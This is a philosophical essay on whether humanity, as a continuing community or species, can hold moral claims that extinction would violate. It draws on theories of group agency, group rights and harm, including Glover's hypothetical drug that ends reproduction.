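Ord writes that cooperation allowed human beings to form "something greater than ourselves." On Finneron-Burns's reading, he means something that could remain the same even if everyone in it were replaced. Languages continue this way. A modern English speaker can't read *Beowulf* without special study, yet children have understood their parents in every generation since it was composed. Humanity could similarly be one community because each generation learns from the one before and teaches the next, even though the first and the last would have very little in common.

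The Stupid Virus would end such a community, since nobody could pass on much of what earlier people knew. In Frick's case, there would be a series of communities, each lasting a single lifetime. One community doesn't automatically inherit another's claims, so if you promised something to humanity in one generation, the next generation's humanity couldn't hold you to it. Someone who arranged for a generation to grow up knowing nothing of its predecessors would also end a community, even if nobody died early and just as many people were born.

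In Last Man Standing, the community has not ended yet, because the two survivors can still talk to each other, remember what happened and teach their children. Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity is nevertheless over, and most people who worry about extinction wouldn't be reassured that a couple had survived. But someone who inflicts a fatal wound wrongs the victim even before she dies. People who think that humanity has claims can likewise say that the catastrophe wronged humanity without saying that it ended humanity.

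Perhaps members of a community also have to accept one another as members. The philosopher Adam Morton discusses a similar idea in his blog post *species identity*. He thinks we should care about future humans mainly because they will see the world much as we do and identify with us, as we identify with them. Suppose our descendants torture children as an art form and regard us as too primitive to be their own kind. Morton thinks we should then stop regarding them as "us", and should help a rival species against them if that species supports what we care about most.

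That may be right about whom to help, but it is a poor test of whether a community has survived, because a community can disown its past or become much worse and still be the same community. When the Bolshevik government repudiated the tsar's debts in 1918, the foreign lenders could reasonably answer that Russia still owed them the money, however little the new government identified with the old one.

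A bigger difficulty is that human beings have not always formed a single community. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years. If ignorance of one another divides Frick's generations into separate humanities, it seems it should have divided these peoples too. Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity just means human beings collectively, then groups living independently on different planets would still make up one humanity, but a community account suggests they would not.

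Perhaps humanity is younger than the human species. Several communities may have merged over the past few centuries, often through conquest, into one whose members trade, study the same science and argue about the same dangers. If so, any claim held by humanity as a whole is fairly recent. That wouldn't make the claim weaker now, but it would make it harder to say that prehistoric people belonged to the same claim-bearer as people today.

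### Whether humanity has to flourish

Finneron-Burns combines several of these ideas by defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing." On this definition, humanity has ended in all three of her cases. The couple in Last Man Standing are unlikely to flourish or to continue scientific and cultural progress; victims of the virus have lost their reason; and nobody in Hell on Earth flourishes. Humanity would also end if machines replaced human beings, even machines that could do everything people can.

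Finneron-Burns defends the bodily requirement with a distinction from Bernard Williams. From the point of view of the universe, it may not matter which species has reason and culture, but it can matter *to us* because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects that we would need a strong reason why this kinship should matter before we let it guide our choices. Someone who thinks humanity has claims may have a simpler reason to want such a requirement, which is that a line of living people who descend from one another, unlike intelligence in general, is a particular thing with a history.

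The requirement of flourishing is harder to defend. Frick wrote that we have reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, not that it "grimly soldiers on." Finneron-Burns points out that this could mean two things. Flourishing might be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends if everyone becomes wretched. Or it might be what makes humanity valuable, so that humanity would continue but lose its value. Her own definition follows the first reading.

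If humanity is supposed to hold claims, it seems that it should still exist when everyone is wretched. A torture victim still exists when her life becomes miserable, so her torturer continues to wrong her. If humanity didn't survive in the same way, the government in Hell on Earth could wrong it only while bringing the misery about. And if people overthrew that government ten years later, they would be creating a new humanity, when it seems much more natural to say that they had freed the old one.

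People also disagree about what it is to flourish. Cremer and Kemp raise a related objection, that defining existential risk as the loss of a great deal of value ties the whole field to one group's values. They criticize a "techno-utopian" approach whose utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions most people don't share. Finneron-Burns doesn't accept those assumptions either, but her definition has a similar problem. A monk and a venture capitalist might disagree about whether a society of contented farmers was flourishing. On her definition, they would also disagree about whether humanity still existed, and so whether anyone could still owe it anything.

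Finneron-Burns wants a definition that captures what people care about when they hope to prevent extinction, and for that purpose it makes sense to include what they value. Mogensen likewise thinks the right meaning of "humanity" depends on why we are interested in its survival. People who want to conserve what is valuable now will want future people to resemble us in mind and body. Others care more about which values will govern the future, and could accept very alien descendants as long as the changes came about for the right reasons. These are sensible ways to decide what future to hope for, but if you owe something to someone, you normally have to know who they are before you can ask what would be good for them.

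### Whether the living can redefine humanity

Jane Loo suggests that people's own desires help determine what humanity is. Her doctoral thesis, *On the survival of humanity* (2021), has the same title as Frick's paper. She found that existing accounts of what makes something the same group can't tell us who humanity is, because philosophers designed them for other purposes. An account designed for this question didn't work either. Loo thinks all these accounts fail because they define a group's identity without reference to its members' perspective.

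Loo instead proposes a "desire-first" account, in which what a group includes at one time, and what makes it the same group later, both depend in part on the desires of the people who might belong to it. If this account is correct for humanity, and if people have certain desires about what its survival requires, then humanity can outlive *Homo sapiens*. Loo doesn't claim to know whether it will, but her account offers a procedure for answering that question from people's desires.

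This fits some familiar groups quite well. Suppose a church choir loses its church, moves to a pub and starts singing jazz. Whether it is still the same choir seems to depend partly on whether the singers see themselves as continuing it.

In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend a similar view about individual people. In their example, Martha and Phyllida agree about everything a teletransporter does, including that it preserves a traveller's psychology but not her physical continuity. Martha cares about psychological continuity and Phyllida about physical continuity. On this view each is right about herself, so Martha would survive the journey and Phyllida would not.

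If desires can settle what a person survives, perhaps they can also settle what humanity survives. But then it seems the living could escape a duty to preserve humanity by changing their minds about what counts as its survival. Suppose that a week before taking Glover's drug, everyone votes that humanity will continue as long as its libraries are standing. If the vote made this true, the last generation could take the drug without ending humanity.

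The vote wouldn't work even on a desire-first view. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say people can't choose or change these desires at will, so a vote might change how people use a word without changing what they want. They also say a connection between earlier and later stages of a person counts only if an ideally rational person who knew the relevant facts could want it. A similar condition for humanity might exclude desires that rest on confusion.

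These restrictions make redefinition harder but don't rule it out. Glover's drug already makes people content to have no children, and a slightly stronger drug might remove any wish for humanity to outlast them. The same desires could fade over a few generations without a drug, even if nobody was irrational or misinformed. If only the desires of the living counted, humanity would lose its claim to continue when nobody alive wanted it to, which is when the claim would matter most.

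Perhaps the desires of earlier generations also count. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow that a person's earlier self can regard a later self as the same person while the later self disagrees. On their view, neither is mistaken, because each stage of a life determines who the person is from its own perspective. Applied to humanity, this would mean that the last generation couldn't change what had been true from its ancestors' perspective. If those ancestors wanted living successors, then for them the drug ends humanity, whatever the people who take it think. But then there would be no single answer to whether humanity had survived. It's hard to see how anyone could owe a duty to something that exists from some perspectives and not from others.

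It may be better to give desires a smaller role, which Loo's words "in part" would allow. Members' attitudes could settle borderline cases, such as whether a community of evolved descendants is still humanity. But whatever anyone wanted, humanity would survive only if there were still people, or descendants suitably like them, who learned from the generation before. On this view, the living can end humanity, but they can't also make it count as surviving. Similarly, the parliament of Czechoslovakia voted in November 1992 to dissolve the country at the end of the year. That vote ended the state, and no other wording could have both ended it and preserved it.

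The continuing community is therefore the best candidate for a claim-bearer. It is distinct from its members at any one time, can outlive them, and can be badly off without ceasing to exist. The species is also possible, but a claim held by the species would cover Glover's drug and not the Stupid Virus. People now alive may hold some claims jointly, though those claims would not outlast them. However, the human community has nothing comparable to a company's directors or the parliament that could act for Czechoslovakia, so it is unclear whether it is organised enough to hold a claim at all.

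## Whether a group can hold claims of its own

Suppose you sign a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme, and then do nothing. You seem to have wronged the university, and it would still have a complaint even if everyone who worked there when you signed had since left. Lovett and Riedener use this case in *Group agents and moral status* to ask what people can owe to organisations. Humanity also outlasts its members, so perhaps it can hold claims if the university can. But humanity, unlike the university, has no officers who can accept your promise and complain when you break it.

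### What a claim-bearer needs

On the will theory, someone with a claim controls another person's duty. H. L. A. Hart, the theory's best-known modern defender, called the claim-holder "a small scale sovereign" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She must be able to make decisions about the duty and communicate them. Babies can't do this, though Hart allowed guardians to exercise a child's rights until the child is old enough to take over. Companies can. A bank, for example, can call in a loan, extend it or write it off, and the borrower knows who is entitled to tell her what the bank has decided.

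On the will theory, the holder of a claim must be able to waive the duty owed to it or demand that the duty be performed. Nobody can yet do either on behalf of humanity, so on this theory humanity has no claims at present.

On the interest theory, a claim-bearer must be able to benefit. In Lovett and Riedener's version, A has a claim against B that B do something if and only if A has a legitimate interest in B's doing it that is weighty enough to put B under a duty. A has an interest in something only if it would make A's life go better for A. A sadist's interest in other people's suffering isn't legitimate, because he shouldn't want them to suffer. Your interest in a rival not applying for a job is legitimate but usually too weak to put her under a duty, because it doesn't greatly outweigh her interest in applying. So a group must have a welfare to hold such a claim, though it doesn't need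 directors.

Even when a group holds a right, the justification may be other people's interests. Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, gives the example of a corporation's right to buy property. This right is irreducible in the sense that it isn't a bundle of shareholders' rights, because no shareholder can sell the firm's warehouse, and the firm keeps the warehouse when the shares change hands. But perhaps companies should have such rights only because this is useful to people. A group right would be fundamental if its justification didn't rest on the rights or interests of anyone else, including the group's members.

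Humanity already has a legal right that does not reduce to the rights of individuals. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) vests rights to the resources of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction in "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. No individual owns a share of the seabed. Still, the arrangement presumably exists to benefit people, and it would have no purpose if there were nobody to benefit.

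The same would be true of a moral claim to continue existing if it were justified only by people's interests. In Glover's case, everyone alive has stopped minding whether they have successors, so a claim based on their interests would have disappeared too. If humanity has a complaint against the people who take the drug, that complaint probably has to rest on a fundamental right.

### Agents without feelings

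Most philosophers who work on group agency think that organisations can do wrong but have no fundamental rights. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is the best-known defence of the idea that groups can have beliefs and aims of their own.

A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts. For example, three trustees of a charity might agree that it should repair a village well if and only if the well is contaminated, the charity's engineers can fix it, and the repair is affordable. Each trustee doubts a different condition, so each condition gets two votes out of three. If the charity decides by voting on each condition, it will conclude that it should repair the well, although every trustee thinks it shouldn't.

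Collins describes two tests for whether a group is an agent, and many organisations pass both. A functionalist looks for internal structures, such as committees and chains of command, that keep the group's attitudes fairly consistent and lead it to take the means to its ends. An interpretivist asks whether outsiders can best explain and predict the group's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims, as people do when they expect a bank to pursue profit.

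Humanity does badly on both. There is no procedure for turning the opinions of eight billion people into an opinion of humanity's. Treating humanity as having aims is also not very informative. In Paris in 2015, almost every government agreed to limit global warming, yet the world emitted more carbon dioxide in 2024 than in 2015. An observer who attributed the Paris target to humanity would have predicted a fall in emissions, and would have done better to study what particular governments, firms and households wanted.

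On List and Pettit's view, becoming an agent would not be enough to give humanity fundamental rights. Their working assumption was that groups lack whatever makes individual human beings distinctively valuable, such as the right kind of sentience, and they thought that something is good only if it is good for human beings or other sentient creatures. They did think that group agents should have legal rights, though *The normative standing of group agents* (Briggs 2012) reports that they thought these should be more limited than the rights of individuals.

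Kendy Hess, who also believes in corporate agency, argued for this assumption in 2013. She thought people have rights because they are vulnerable to certain painful and pleasant experiences. If nobody could be hungry or humiliated, it wouldn't really matter whether others respected their property or listened to them. A corporation can want money and take steps to get it, but it feels nothing when it goes bankrupt.

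List and Pettit also remarked that individuals create group agents, and that the case for or against equal rights should be made in the reasoning of individuals. As Collins points out, parents create their children, but it doesn't follow that the parents' reasoning alone should settle what rights the children have. Hess's argument is better, though someone could reject it by following Kant and basing rights on autonomy instead of experience. Organisations seem to have a kind of autonomy, so a Kantian may have to accept that they have rights. Collins reports that philosophers have tended to treat this result as a reason to reject the Kantian view.

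If Hess is right, organising humanity would not help, since a world government would be no more sentient than a bank.

### Members' interest in acting together

Lovett and Riedener agree that nobody really owes anything to an organisation. Hardly anyone believes that Goldman Sachs has a moral right to vote, or that breaking up Standard Oil was comparable to killing a person. But they think this leaves a puzzle, because promises to organisations seem binding, and someone who had a wonderful childhood in an orphanage seems to owe it some help when it runs short of money.

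If you owe these things to individual members of the organisation, then once the orphanage has replaced its staff, you should be helping retired social workers rather than the orphanage. You may not even owe them gratitude, since on the usual view people don't earn it by doing what their job requires. And if you did owe them something, sending them flowers would be enough.

Lovett and Riedener are equally doubtful that the organisation's own features could explain the debt. Goldman Sachs is an agent, so if agency were enough for every kind of claim, it would have a claim to vote. If claims require welfare and organisations have none, then no one could owe it to an organisation to keep a promise. They find it arbitrary to say that agency is enough for claims to gratitude and promise-keeping but that only welfare gives rise to claims to life and the vote, because ending an agent's existence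 impairs its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

Lovett and Riedener's own solution, the Group Interest View, starts from Aristotle's thought that people have an interest in doing things well and in being with others. They add that people have an interest in doing things well *together*, as part of a successful group agent. Breaking your promise to Oxford impairs the university's ability to act, which is bad for everyone who willingly takes part in running it. You therefore owe it to the current members to keep the promise. If you break it, the best way to make up for it is to help the university, because you set back the members' interest in its success.

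This explains why an organisation's claims appear to stay with it when its members change, and why organisations don't seem to have a weighty right to life. John D. Rockefeller had an interest in the survival of Standard Oil, his grand project, but Lovett and Riedener think the interests of competitors and customers outweighed his. It would still be wrong to break up a company for little or no reason.

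The view implies very little for humanity at present, because humanity has no agency for anyone to take part in. Lovett and Riedener doubt that a loose fandom of Japanese animation is an agent at all. If it is, they say, it is "closer to a hummingbird than to a human being", and its members have less at stake in it than they would in a university. People seem to owe something like gratitude to a fandom that has given them good times, and perhaps they can owe something similar to humanity. On the Group Interest View, though, they owe any such debt to the other members.

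An organised humanity would be a far more impressive agent, and its participants would have a correspondingly strong interest in its success. But participation benefits only those who endorse it. Lovett and Riedener use this condition to argue that someone forced to cook in a restaurant gets nothing from its success. People who have taken Glover's drug are content for humanity to end, so it is hard to see whose interest in continuing it they would harm.

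One of Lovett and Riedener's premises might still count against the drug. They think that when the value of something has benefited you, and not by accident, you have a weighty reason to want it to keep its valuable properties. Their examples include the Grand Canyon and the tradition of Zen meditation, neither of which is an agent. Everyone in the last generation has benefited from languages and medicines that earlier people developed, so they presumably ought to want the human community to go on. On the Group Interest View, however, this principle only stops people from appealing to their own reluctance to help, and creates no claim unless somebody else has an interest in being helped.

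### Feeling on a group's behalf

Collins accepts for the sake of argument that only sentient beings have fundamental rights, but she thinks organisations can borrow sentience from their members. She begins with List and Pettit's view that a group is blameworthy if it faces a morally significant choice, can make moral judgements about its options, and controls which it takes. Collins replies that complex machines could meet these conditions, yet we don't think it appropriate to blame them, because they can't suffer or feel remorse. So if companies are blameworthy, they must have something the machines lack.

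Collins finds it in employees who feel bad about what their company has done. On her account, a group is aware of having done wrong if a member has a felt awareness that "this first-personal agent" did wrong, where the agent is the group. The member must have this awareness

- within the remit of her role
- because of her role
- while performing her role
- while adopting the group's point of view.

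The group's point of view is the set of beliefs and preferences produced by its procedures and culture. Collins extends the account to other emotions. Suppose her university drops in the international rankings. As a private person she might not care about rankings, but in the university's culture staff are expected to care, and she feels humiliated as a member of staff. Collins thinks this humiliation belongs to the university. If she felt hungry at work, the university would not be hungry, because her role has nothing to do with hunger and her hunger would not express any attitude of the university's.

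Collins attributes the emotion as a whole to the university, along with any right based on it. Her reason is that an emotion includes beliefs and preferences as well as a feeling, and in this case the beliefs and preferences come from the university. This may seem to count one experience twice, but she grants that there is only one feeling and one subject of experience, just as only one mouth moves when a press officer speaks for a company.

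However, humiliation seems to matter morally because of how it feels, and the employee supplies that feeling. Collins says the humiliation is bad for the employee only insofar as she is operating as part of the university. But someone who spent thirty years feeling her employer's humiliation would have had a worse life, even if she forgot about it each evening. She seems to be the one who suffered, whether or not she had adopted her employer's point of view.

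Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only modest rights. Collins suggests that a group may have a right that others not gratuitously cause it bad emotions. She doubts that groups have rights to vote or to free speech on this basis, since human beings have those rights largely because of their dignity and equal moral worth. She also finds it plausible that individuals' rights often take priority when they conflict with those of groups.

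Humanity currently fails Collins's conditions. Being human isn't a role with duties attached, and people who are parents, judges and teachers hold those roles in families, courts and schools. Astronauts may come closest to being an exception, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to regard them as "envoys of mankind". An astronaut might feel proud within that role and because of it. But she could only imagine humanity's point of view, not adopt it, because humanity has no procedures that would give it one.

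Even if humanity met the conditions, it would still lack the claim it needs. If humanity had officials who could feel dread on its behalf, threatening it with nuclear war might wrong it by causing that dread. But in Glover's case, nobody feels dread, in an official role or otherwise, and afterwards nobody is left to feel anything. Even if the last generation acts wrongly, it doesn't cause the kind of emotion that Collins's group rights protect against.

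### Giving corporations the benefit of the doubt

Collins mentions Kenneth Silver as another exception to the consensus. Silver argued in 2019 that anyone who believes in corporate agency should be open to the idea that corporations deserve moral consideration for their own sake. Philosophers have suggested that a being might deserve such consideration because it has ends of its own, can reason practically, can care, can feel pleasure and pain, or is conscious. Silver thinks believers in corporate agency should accept that corporations qualify on each of these views.

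Ends are the easiest to attribute to a company. A strategy can be good for a company in the long run even if every current shareholder, employee and customer is gone before it pays off. Pain is harder, but Silver points out that companies have states that function somewhat like it, since they pursue certain things and react badly when they fail to get them. He thinks people are poorly placed to judge whether corporations are conscious, because corporations are built so differently from humans. If we wrongly assumed that they felt nothing, we might be mistreating a whole class of beings.

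Silver's argument depends on premises about agency, so most of it doesn't apply to humanity. His appeal to ends might, because the version he discusses comes from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who extended respect to plants and microorganisms, which aren't agents either. A theory this broad could include humanity as it is now, provided that things can go well or badly for humanity itself, which is a separate question.

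The appeal to uncertainty about consciousness also doesn't require a group to have a constitution or a board of directors. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States might be conscious according to a theory that ties consciousness to integrating information. List replied that such groups don't integrate information in the way the theory requires. If that is true of a single country, it is probably true of humanity, whose members mostly share neither a language nor a government. Even if humanity were conscious, we wouldn't know whether it wanted to continue existing. Silver himself observes that corporations don't fear death and may readily agree to be broken up for enough money.

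### Groups without an organisation

So far, humanity's lack of organisation has counted heavily against its having claims of its own. Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, argue that being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have moral status. On their view, moral theory determines which groups have rights, and a theory could in principle recognise groups that aren't agents. This seems right, since we owe a good deal to a baby even though it is not much of an agent. But someone still has to supply a plausible theory that recognises unorganised groups.

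A group does need to be organised to hold certain claims. A promise, for example, binds only if someone accepts it, which is why Lovett and Riedener think you can't make a promise to a fandom. A scientist who promises humanity that she will never work on weapons has at most made a promise to whoever was listening.

It may be easier to make demands *on* an unorganised group. In the central example of Knudsen's *Groups and Second-Person Competence* (2025), the members of a loosely structured group in an adventure race see a child fall into a lake. None of them is big enough to rescue the child alone, so they exchange glances and do it together. Knudsen thinks a group like this can be answerable to the child if it can sympathise, act on its sympathy, and feel something like guilt when it fails. The members have to do these things because they are part of the group, adjusting to one another as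 they go.

Eight billion people can't exchange glances, though news of a disaster sometimes causes concern around the world. Even if humanity occasionally met Knudsen's conditions, that would show only that others can hold people jointly responsible. Having a claim is different, since the child in the lake has a claim to help without being responsible for anything. Knudsen also leans toward the view that in such cases we blame the members together rather than some further entity, as one might tell one's family "you all owe me an apology".

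Lyon (2022), in *Can social groups be units of normative concern?*, argues that unorganised groups can matter in a different way. We can sensibly say that women as a group are better off than they were a century ago, and make policy on that basis, without knowing which women will benefit. Lyon still thinks individual human beings are the ultimate reason to care how a group fares. By the same reasoning, people could judge policies by their effect on humanity's prospects, but it wouldn't follow that anyone owed humanity a better policy.

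Joseph Raz comes closer to giving an unorganised group a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* distinguishes between treating a group as a moral entity with a standing like an individual's and treating its rights as ones that the members hold jointly. Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is of the joint kind. He set three conditions for a collective right:

- Some aspect of human beings' interests justifies putting others under a duty.
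- These are the interests of individuals, as members of a group, in a public good, and the right is a right to that good because it serves those interests.
- No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

National self-determination is the standard example of a group claim. One citizen's interest in living in a self-governing country can't oblige an empire to withdraw, but the interests of millions of citizens might.

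Something similar could be true of human survival. Suppose that a company's project carries a small risk of ending civilisation in two hundred years. Hardly anyone alive has more than a modest stake in whether people flourish then. One person's stake probably wouldn't be enough to forbid a valuable project, but eight billion such stakes together might be. Anyone who agrees with Scanlon that we should compare individuals' objections one at a time would reject adding the stakes together, but many people would find it reasonable. If they are right, people together can have a claim that none of them has alone, even without a world parliament.

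The claim still belongs to people, and they cannot hold it against everyone. As *Group rights and shared interests* explains, if a group's rights simply belong to its members jointly, the group can have rights against outsiders but not against its own members. Every human being is a member of humanity, so humanity as a whole could not hold such a right against any human being. This isn't a serious problem in the case of the risky project, because everyone outside the company can hold the right against the people inside it. Most realistic threats to humanity are like this, with a few people endangering the rest. But when all of humanity takes Glover's drug, no one is outside the group to hold the right.

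### Whether the United Nations could act for humanity

Unlike humanity as a whole, the United Nations has a charter, voting rules, official positions on many subjects, and staff who act in defined roles. It can also hold claims. After assassins killed its mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the organisation could seek compensation. The Court advised in 1949 that it could, including for damage to the United Nations itself.

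That claim, however, belonged to the United Nations and not to humanity. Humanity can outlast such an organization, as it outlasted the League of Nations, the United Nations' predecessor, which voted to dissolve itself in April 1946. The members of the United Nations are states, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with 1.4 billion. Many governments don't let their citizens choose who represents them. Lovett and Riedener argue that ordinary people under an autocracy don't properly take part in what their state does, so they would hardly be taking part in what it does at the United Nations. People who have died or haven't been born yet have no representatives there.

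A court-appointed guardian protects interests that a child already has. The United Nations could perhaps do the same for humanity, but only if humanity has a good of its own, because appointing a guardian would not create one.

A better-designed organisation might include every living person and give them real control. On the will theory, humanity could then hold claims. But anyone who can insist on a claim can usually also waive it. If everyone voted to take Glover's drug, humanity would apparently have consented to its own end. The organisation's constitution could forbid such a waiver, as the German constitution forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity. But then nobody could waive the claim, and on a strict will theory a claim that nobody can waive isn't a right.

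The table shows what each theory implies for humanity as it is and as it might become, and whether humanity would have a complaint in Glover's case.

| Theory | Humanity now | An organised humanity | A complaint about Glover's drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will theory | No claims | Claims it can waive | No, if everyone agrees to take it |
| Kantian views based on autonomy | No claims | Claims to respect for its choices | Probably not, if ending is its own choice |
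| List and Pettit, and Hess | No fundamental claims | No fundamental claims | No |
| Lovett and Riedener | No claims | No claims, though willing participants have some | No |
| Collins | No claims | Claims against gratuitous bad emotions | No |
| Silver | Perhaps, if it has ends or experiences without being an agent | Probably some claims | Only if it still aims to continue |
| Raz | Members may have joint claims | Members may have joint claims | No |

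Organising humanity makes little difference in the last column because the living would run the organisation. If its aims and feelings came from them, it would be content for humanity to end once they were. Humanity could have a complaint that the living can't remove in this way only if it had a good that doesn't depend on what they want, as a child's health doesn't depend on what its parents want.

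## Whether humanity itself can be harmed

A poor diet is bad for a child regardless of what anyone wants. If extinction could be bad for humanity in the same way, humanity might have a complaint against the people who take Glover's drug, however content they were. Humanity wouldn't have to be an agent, but it would need a good of its own that others could set back.

### Beings with interests

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what sorts of things can have rights. People should look after the Taj Mahal, but they don't owe this to the building. Its custodians repair it for the sake of those who take pride in it or enjoy looking at it, because a building has no sake of its own. By contrast, a trustee who manages money left to a dog has to look out for the dog's interests and make sure that nobody cheats it.

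Feinberg concluded that only beings that have interests, or can have them, can have rights. Someone must be able to represent a right-holder, and no one can represent a thing without interests. A right-holder must also be able to benefit, which a thing with no good of its own can't do.

This "interest principle" resembles the interest theory of rights, but Feinberg was strict about what counts as an interest. He thought interests come from desires and aims, which require something like beliefs. A car needs oil to run, but it is no tragedy for the car when the oil runs out, and he thought much the same of a tree that needs water. People say that a bush flourishes when a gardener pinches off its dead flowers, although this frustrates its natural tendency to make seeds. The pinching really serves the gardener's interest in having more flowers.

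On this view, an individual elephant can have interests but its species can't, because a collection has no beliefs or desires. Feinberg agreed that people have a duty to protect endangered species, but he thought they owe it to future human beings. Unlike species, states and churches have rules and officials, and he was willing to talk about their interests as long as everyone understood these to be their members' interests.

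Feinberg then considered a case much like Glover's, in which everyone agrees never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world has converted to a religion that forbids sex. He thought the end of our species would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy" but would violate nobody's rights, because future people have rights against us only if they will exist, and in this case they won't. He didn't ask whether humanity itself could have a moral complaint, but what he says about species and states implies that it couldn't.

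Under Feinberg's principle, humanity wouldn't have to notice a harm to suffer it. He thought that someone who spreads lies about you in a remote part of the country injures you even if you never find out, because you have an interest in your reputation as well as in your feelings. He also thought that some of a person's interests survive her death. But the victim of the lies does care about her reputation, and the dead once cared about what would happen after them. Humanity, as distinct from its members, doesn't seem to have cared about anything.

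Perhaps humanity's interests are still developing. Feinberg said that a newborn baby has a right to grow up because its interests are already emerging, even though it has no desire to grow up and may not yet be capable of having one. If people might one day organise humanity into an agent with aims of its own, humanity could already have a similar right.

Feinberg's own remarks about potential count against likening humanity's potential to a baby's. Orange powder is potential orange juice because you need only add water. With enough cement it would also become a building block, but nobody would call it a potential building block, because the cement would be mainly responsible for the result. A baby needs food and care, but the rest of its development comes largely from its own nature. Humanity would acquire aims only if people wrote a constitution, set up offices and agreed to obey the officials,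 which looks much more like adding cement. A baby can also feel pain from the start, which Feinberg thought might be enough by itself to give it an interest.

### Whether a species has interests

Some environmental philosophers, the best known of whom is Holmes Rolston III, think that Feinberg paid too little attention to what a species is. Rolston's *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995) describes a species as a living historical form that passes through individual organisms. A plant may live for a few months while its lineage lasts for millennia. Rolston wrote that the species resists extinction by reproducing with variation, just as the plant resists death. He thought people have reason to save even the tidal shore beggar's-tick, a rare plant that is related to a common weed and is probably no use to anyone.

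Rolston admitted that a species as such doesn't care what happens to it and can't be directly helped or hurt. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the species itself as a victim of extinction. His arguments may still show that a species has final value, but something can have final value without having a moral claim.

Lawrence Johnson made a bolder proposal in 2003. He argued that respect for future generations has to rest on treating humanity as an entity that matters morally. Sandler and Crane (2006), in *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, set out his reasoning in detail. In outline, it is this:

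1. A species is an individual thing with a location in space and time, not a mere collection.
2. It is also a living thing, and a living thing is an ongoing process.
3. A living thing has an interest in whatever helps it to function coherently and effectively as the particular thing it is.
4. So *Homo sapiens* has interests, which are more than the interests of individual people added together.
5. A virtuous person would care about those interests.
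6. Future people will be parts of *Homo sapiens*, so a virtuous person would also care about them.

If this works, it avoids the non-identity problem, because the same species exists whichever energy policy a community chooses. Johnson could say that the cheap policy is worse for *Homo sapiens*, even though it isn't worse for any person.

Sandler and Crane accept that a species is an individual thing, a popular view among philosophers of biology, but they point out that a pretzel is one too. Johnson's argument therefore depends on the claim that species are alive in a sense that gives them interests. They doubt this because a species holds together much more loosely than an organism does and has no fixed set of genes to limit how it develops. Johnson can define "living" broadly enough to include species, but then it's no longer clear that everything living has interests.

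It is also hard to say what a species' interests would be. They can't consist in keeping its present traits, since species often survive by changing. Sandler and Crane think the best answer is that a species functions well when it maintains breeding populations, reproduces and adapts. On their account, it does better if it has a larger population, lasts longer and changes more readily.

This would be a strange good for humanity to have a claim to, because it implies that a miserable population of twenty billion would be better for *Homo sapiens* than a happy population of two billion, if it lasted as long and adapted as easily. People who grieve at the thought of extinction usually grieve for something other than the loss of a breeding population.

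Even if *Homo sapiens* has interests, people might have no duty to take them into account. Sandler and Crane, following the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, observe that you can accept that an oak has interests and still ask whether you should be concerned about them. Johnson answers by appealing to virtue, saying that misanthropy and callousness are signs of bad character. Sandler and Crane agree that they are. But someone who is kind to everyone she meets and worries about future generations is hardly a misanthrope, even if she feels nothing for the biological lineage they belong to.

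A species also doesn't seem to aim at anything beyond what its organisms aim at. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had eaten most of the lichen that kept them alive in winter. Three years later there were 42. The animals had been trying to eat and mate, and nothing had been trying to keep the herd going. When reproduction does preserve a species, it does so as a side effect of what the members do. Unlike reindeer, humans can deliberately try to preserve their species, but that aim belongs to the people who have it rather than to the species.

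We can judge how well something functions without thinking that it has a welfare. This is true of the continuing community, even if it might seem to have a better claim to interests of its own than the species does. The community functions well when each generation learns from the last and adds something for the next, so the Stupid Virus, which destroys everyone's ability to reason, would be a disaster for it. A language can also do badly. When Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, died in Turkey in 1992, Ubykh had been doing badly for a long time, in the sense that hardly anyone spoke it. It would be odd to feel sorry for the language, though its speakers lost something important, and perhaps everyone did.

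### Dying early and ending early

So far the question has been whether anything is good or bad for humanity while it exists. Someone might try to show more directly that extinction is bad for humanity by comparing extinction with a person's death.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we never exist at the same time as our death. The most common reply is the deprivation account, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay "Death". On this account, death is bad for a person because it deprives her of the good life she would otherwise have had.

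Suppose Anna dies in an accident at 30 and would otherwise have lived happily until she was 80. Her death is bad for her because the longer life would have been better for her than the life she had, and the bigger the difference, the worse her death is. Her death can be bad for her even if she isn't in a bad state afterward. If the next fifty years would have been nothing but agony, the longer life would have been worse for her, and her death would be good for her.

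The account doesn't apply to people who never exist, since they have no shorter life to compare with a longer one. But humanity already exists, so a similar argument may apply to it:

1. Humanity exists before extinction.
2. Without the extinction, the same humanity would have continued.
3. Its continued existence would have contained a great deal of good.
4. This would have been good *for humanity*.
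5. So extinction is worse for humanity than continuing would have been.

The first premise is true, and Epicurus's worry applies no more to humanity than to Anna. The argument holds even if humanity doesn't mind what happens to it. Nagel described an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a baby. The man is happy as long as he has a full stomach and a dry nappy, yet something terrible has happened to the person he used to be. If humanity were relevantly like this man, the contentment of Glover's last generation wouldn't show that humanity had lost nothing.

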